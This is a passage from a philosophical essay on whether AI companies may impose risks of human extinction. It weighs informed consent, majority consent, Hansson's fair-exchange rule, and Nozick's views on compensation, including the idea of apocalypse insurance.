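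A launch could maximise everyone's life expectancy and still not be what everyone wants. Parents care whether their children will have children, and many people would mind very much if humanity ended. Bostrom thinks people's concern for living relatives roughly cancels out, since people love their parents as well as their grandchildren. His analysis doesn't cover concern for people not yet born. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks most people would find it crazy to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand years of life. Neither offers survey evidence. Both could be right, since a person might accept a one-in-a-million chance and be appalled by a 20 per cent one.

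### Asking the patients

A surgeon who has calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this requirement became dominant during the twentieth century, replacing the belief that the doctor knows best. It applies even when a refusal will damage the patient's health. The comparison with surgery therefore implies that the people whose lives are at stake should be asked for their consent, though Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion.

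An absolutist can more easily accept consent than benefits as a justification for risk, because the holder of an absolute right may still be free to waive it. Some absolutists deny that a person may consent to being killed, but almost everyone accepts that she may consent to dangerous surgery. If a patient agrees to an operation with a 30 per cent risk of death, the surgeon doesn't violate her right by performing it, whatever the limit on the risks he may impose without her consent.

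It isn't enough to calculate that a person *would* agree to the risk. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want it, because they can't ask her and she may die before she wakes up. But most of the people whom an AI system could kill can be asked. If a company went ahead because it thought they ought to agree for their own good, it would be treating them as old-fashioned doctors treated their patients, which Häggström calls paternalism. He doesn't object to every form of paternalism, but he objects to one that gives people a chance of very long lives along with a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone.

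In his earlier paper, Häggström noted that the taxi driver who wants to jump the opening bridge at least asks his passengers, while Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his next system might endanger. But Häggström doesn't think we can simply transfer the medical rule of informed consent to technology. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between the two, since a doctor typically treats one patient at a time. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent others from having it, but if one person could veto superintelligence, nobody could have it.

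Other risks raise the same problem. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if every risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could stop the others from driving in town, and they could stop him from heating his house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Yet in a later article, which Häggström quotes, he insists that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals then have no right to opt out. The choice therefore seems to be between a rule that would have prevented most technological progress and one that exposes some people to risks they never agreed to.

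An absolutist can avoid the stalemate by giving people a veto only over risks above his limit. Nobody could then forbid a neighbour to drive. Somebody among eight billion people would certainly veto a 5 per cent risk of extinction, so in practice the rule would ban it, as the absolutist already wanted. This would be a real loss to people like the 80-year-old, who may beg for the operation and be unable to have it because a stranger said no. His consent isn't enough because the operation would also risk other people's lives, and he can consent only for himself.

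Häggström proposes collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and said that neither condition was met. He added that companies would need such a mandate even if nobody died, because success would transform the labour market and every other part of society. In 2026, after noticing that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, he granted that requiring everyone's agreement would be a blanket prohibition, which even he finds a bit much, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

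This would be much better than letting a few executives decide, but a majority can't waive the rights of a minority. If 70 per cent of the world's population agreed to a launch, 2.4 billion people would not have agreed, and an absolute right exists to protect people in their position. A town's vote can't authorize a surgeon to operate on an unwilling resident. In addition, more than two billion people are children, who are too young to give informed consent. Parents can consent to a child's surgery only when it is in the child's interest, and children generally have the most to gain from waiting.

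For an absolutist, majority consent makes more sense for risks below the limit. Such a risk still needs a good enough reason, and people disagree about whether longer lives, greater wealth or new scientific knowledge would be good enough. A vote seems a fair way to settle that. It might also be a fair way to choose the exact limit, if morality determines only that it lies somewhere between, say, one in a million and one in a thousand. But there is no worldwide election of this kind, and the voters of one country can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

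### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson looks for a rule that is less demanding than a veto but still considers each person individually, instead of only adding up everyone's benefits and risks. He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, and asks when that right can be overridden. A surplus of total benefits over total risks can't be enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours as long as people elsewhere gained more than the neighbours lost. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, nobody could drive past a stranger who gained nothing from the trip.

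He suggests solving this by considering risks together. A pedestrian who gains nothing from one particular car may still gain from a system that allows everybody, including her, to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may be endangered by a nearby factory whose products she never uses, but use products from another factory that endangers people far away, who buy from the first. If the whole arrangement benefits her, she has less reason to object to any part of it.

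Hansson adds a requirement of fairness. A society could benefit everyone and still be clearly unjust if one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lived in safety and enjoyed nearly all the benefits. His final proposal is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He presents this as preliminary, and it would need more detail before anyone could apply it.

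The rule explains why driving is different from most AI development. Drivers and pedestrians are often the same people, and each accepts about as much risk from others as she imposes on them. A farmer who never uses AI can't impose a risk of extinction on the engineers who endanger him. He might still benefit from the system as a whole if AI companies had to take proper precautions and share their medicine and wealth with everyone, but at present nothing guarantees him a share. Bostrom's figures assume that the farmer would get the same 1,400 years as the companies' shareholders. His paper doesn't cover questions about who would receive most of the benefits, except questions that depend on timing.

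An absolutist could add Hansson's rule to his own but couldn't replace his own with it. The right that Hansson starts from isn't absolute, and his rule sets no upper limit on risk, so a 50 per cent risk of extinction might satisfy it if superintelligence offered everybody an equal chance of living 1,400 years. Hansson sets no limit because he agrees with critics of probability thresholds that a theory of rights gives no principled way to choose one. For risks below an absolutist's limit, though, his rule does something that a limit on probability alone doesn't. It requires that the people in danger get a fair share of the benefits.

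### Can a company pay for the risk?

Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them, and thought his own tradition had no principled answer. Defenders of natural rights believe that stealing even a penny violates a right. They set no minimum size for a harm, so it is hard to see how they could set a minimum probability. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he therefore considers three ways to treat a risky act:

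1. Forbid it, even if the person would pay for any damage.
2. Allow it if he compensates the people he actually harms.
3. Allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

The last two options might seem to conflict with the idea of a side constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick treats a right in this part of the book as a claim not to end up worse off, so others may sometimes cross a person's boundaries without asking if they make up the loss. He makes an exception for injuries that nobody could adequately compensate, which may not be inflicted without consent. Death is the obvious example.

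Nozick also argues against allowing people to injure others as long as they compensate them. A man who hears that a stranger got $2,000 for a broken arm may think the stranger was lucky. But if somebody tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will spend the month in fear. If this were allowed, everybody would be afraid, including those who were never hurt and so never paid. Someone who learns that a stranger may take his car and fully compensate him won't feel the same dread. The argument fits AI fairly well, because many people already fear that it will kill them, and a promise to pay their heirs would hardly calm them.

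Payment after a death does nothing for the dead person, but Nozick suggests a way for people at risk to benefit while they are alive. Suppose a company must pay $10 million to the estate of anyone it kills, and a man has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. He can sell the right to that payment to an investor for up to $10. A rule that compensates only victims would then, in effect, pay everyone at risk. Nobody would be fully compensated for being killed, but each person might consider the arrangement reasonable beforehand.

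Compensation can't work for extinction. If an AI system killed everyone, no families, insurers or courts would be left, so nobody could enforce the debt. People couldn't sell their claims in advance either, because investors wouldn't buy the right to a payment they couldn't live to collect. A company that owed compensation only to its victims would have no financial reason to care whether its system killed everyone or nearly everyone, because it couldn't pay in either case.

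That leaves a ban or payment beforehand. A proposal known as "apocalypse insurance" would make companies pay everyone they endanger, immediately and in proportion to the risk, whereas ordinary insurance pays only after a loss. It is meant to make reckless projects too expensive by charging companies for the danger they create.

Suppose people valued small risks as if a life were worth $1 million, which is much less than many rich countries assume in their safety rules. A company that imposed a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would owe each person $1, or $8 billion in total. For a 1 per cent risk, it would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, which is more than half of what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that from its own funds. It might offer people a share of its future profits instead, but those who doubted they would live to receive any would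 want a very large share.

The compensation scheme would discourage large risks, but it doesn't fit an absolute right unless people can refuse the payment. Giving them that choice would again let any one person veto the project. Without it, the company may expose people to a forbidden risk at a price they never accepted. The price would also depend on disputed estimates of the risk. An absolutist can more easily accept compulsory payment for risks below his limit, where it would give people some of the fair share that Hansson wants them to have.

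Compensation is more useful for disasters that leave survivors. Even then, a company may be unable to pay for all the damage it causes, which weakens its reason to prevent the damage. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses making the government the insurer of last resort and charging companies for the cover. It argues that the fees should reflect the actual risk. Under one scheme for nuclear power, by contrast, operators paid according to their plants' maximum output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee.

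Compensation can help most when people are displaced rather than killed, because they are alive to receive it. A worker who loses her income to a machine can receive another income, and a family that has to move can buy another house. Whether they have been treated fairly would still depend on the amount and on whether they had a choice. A loss of political power is harder to compensate, because people who had given up control of the government would have no sure way to make it keep paying them.
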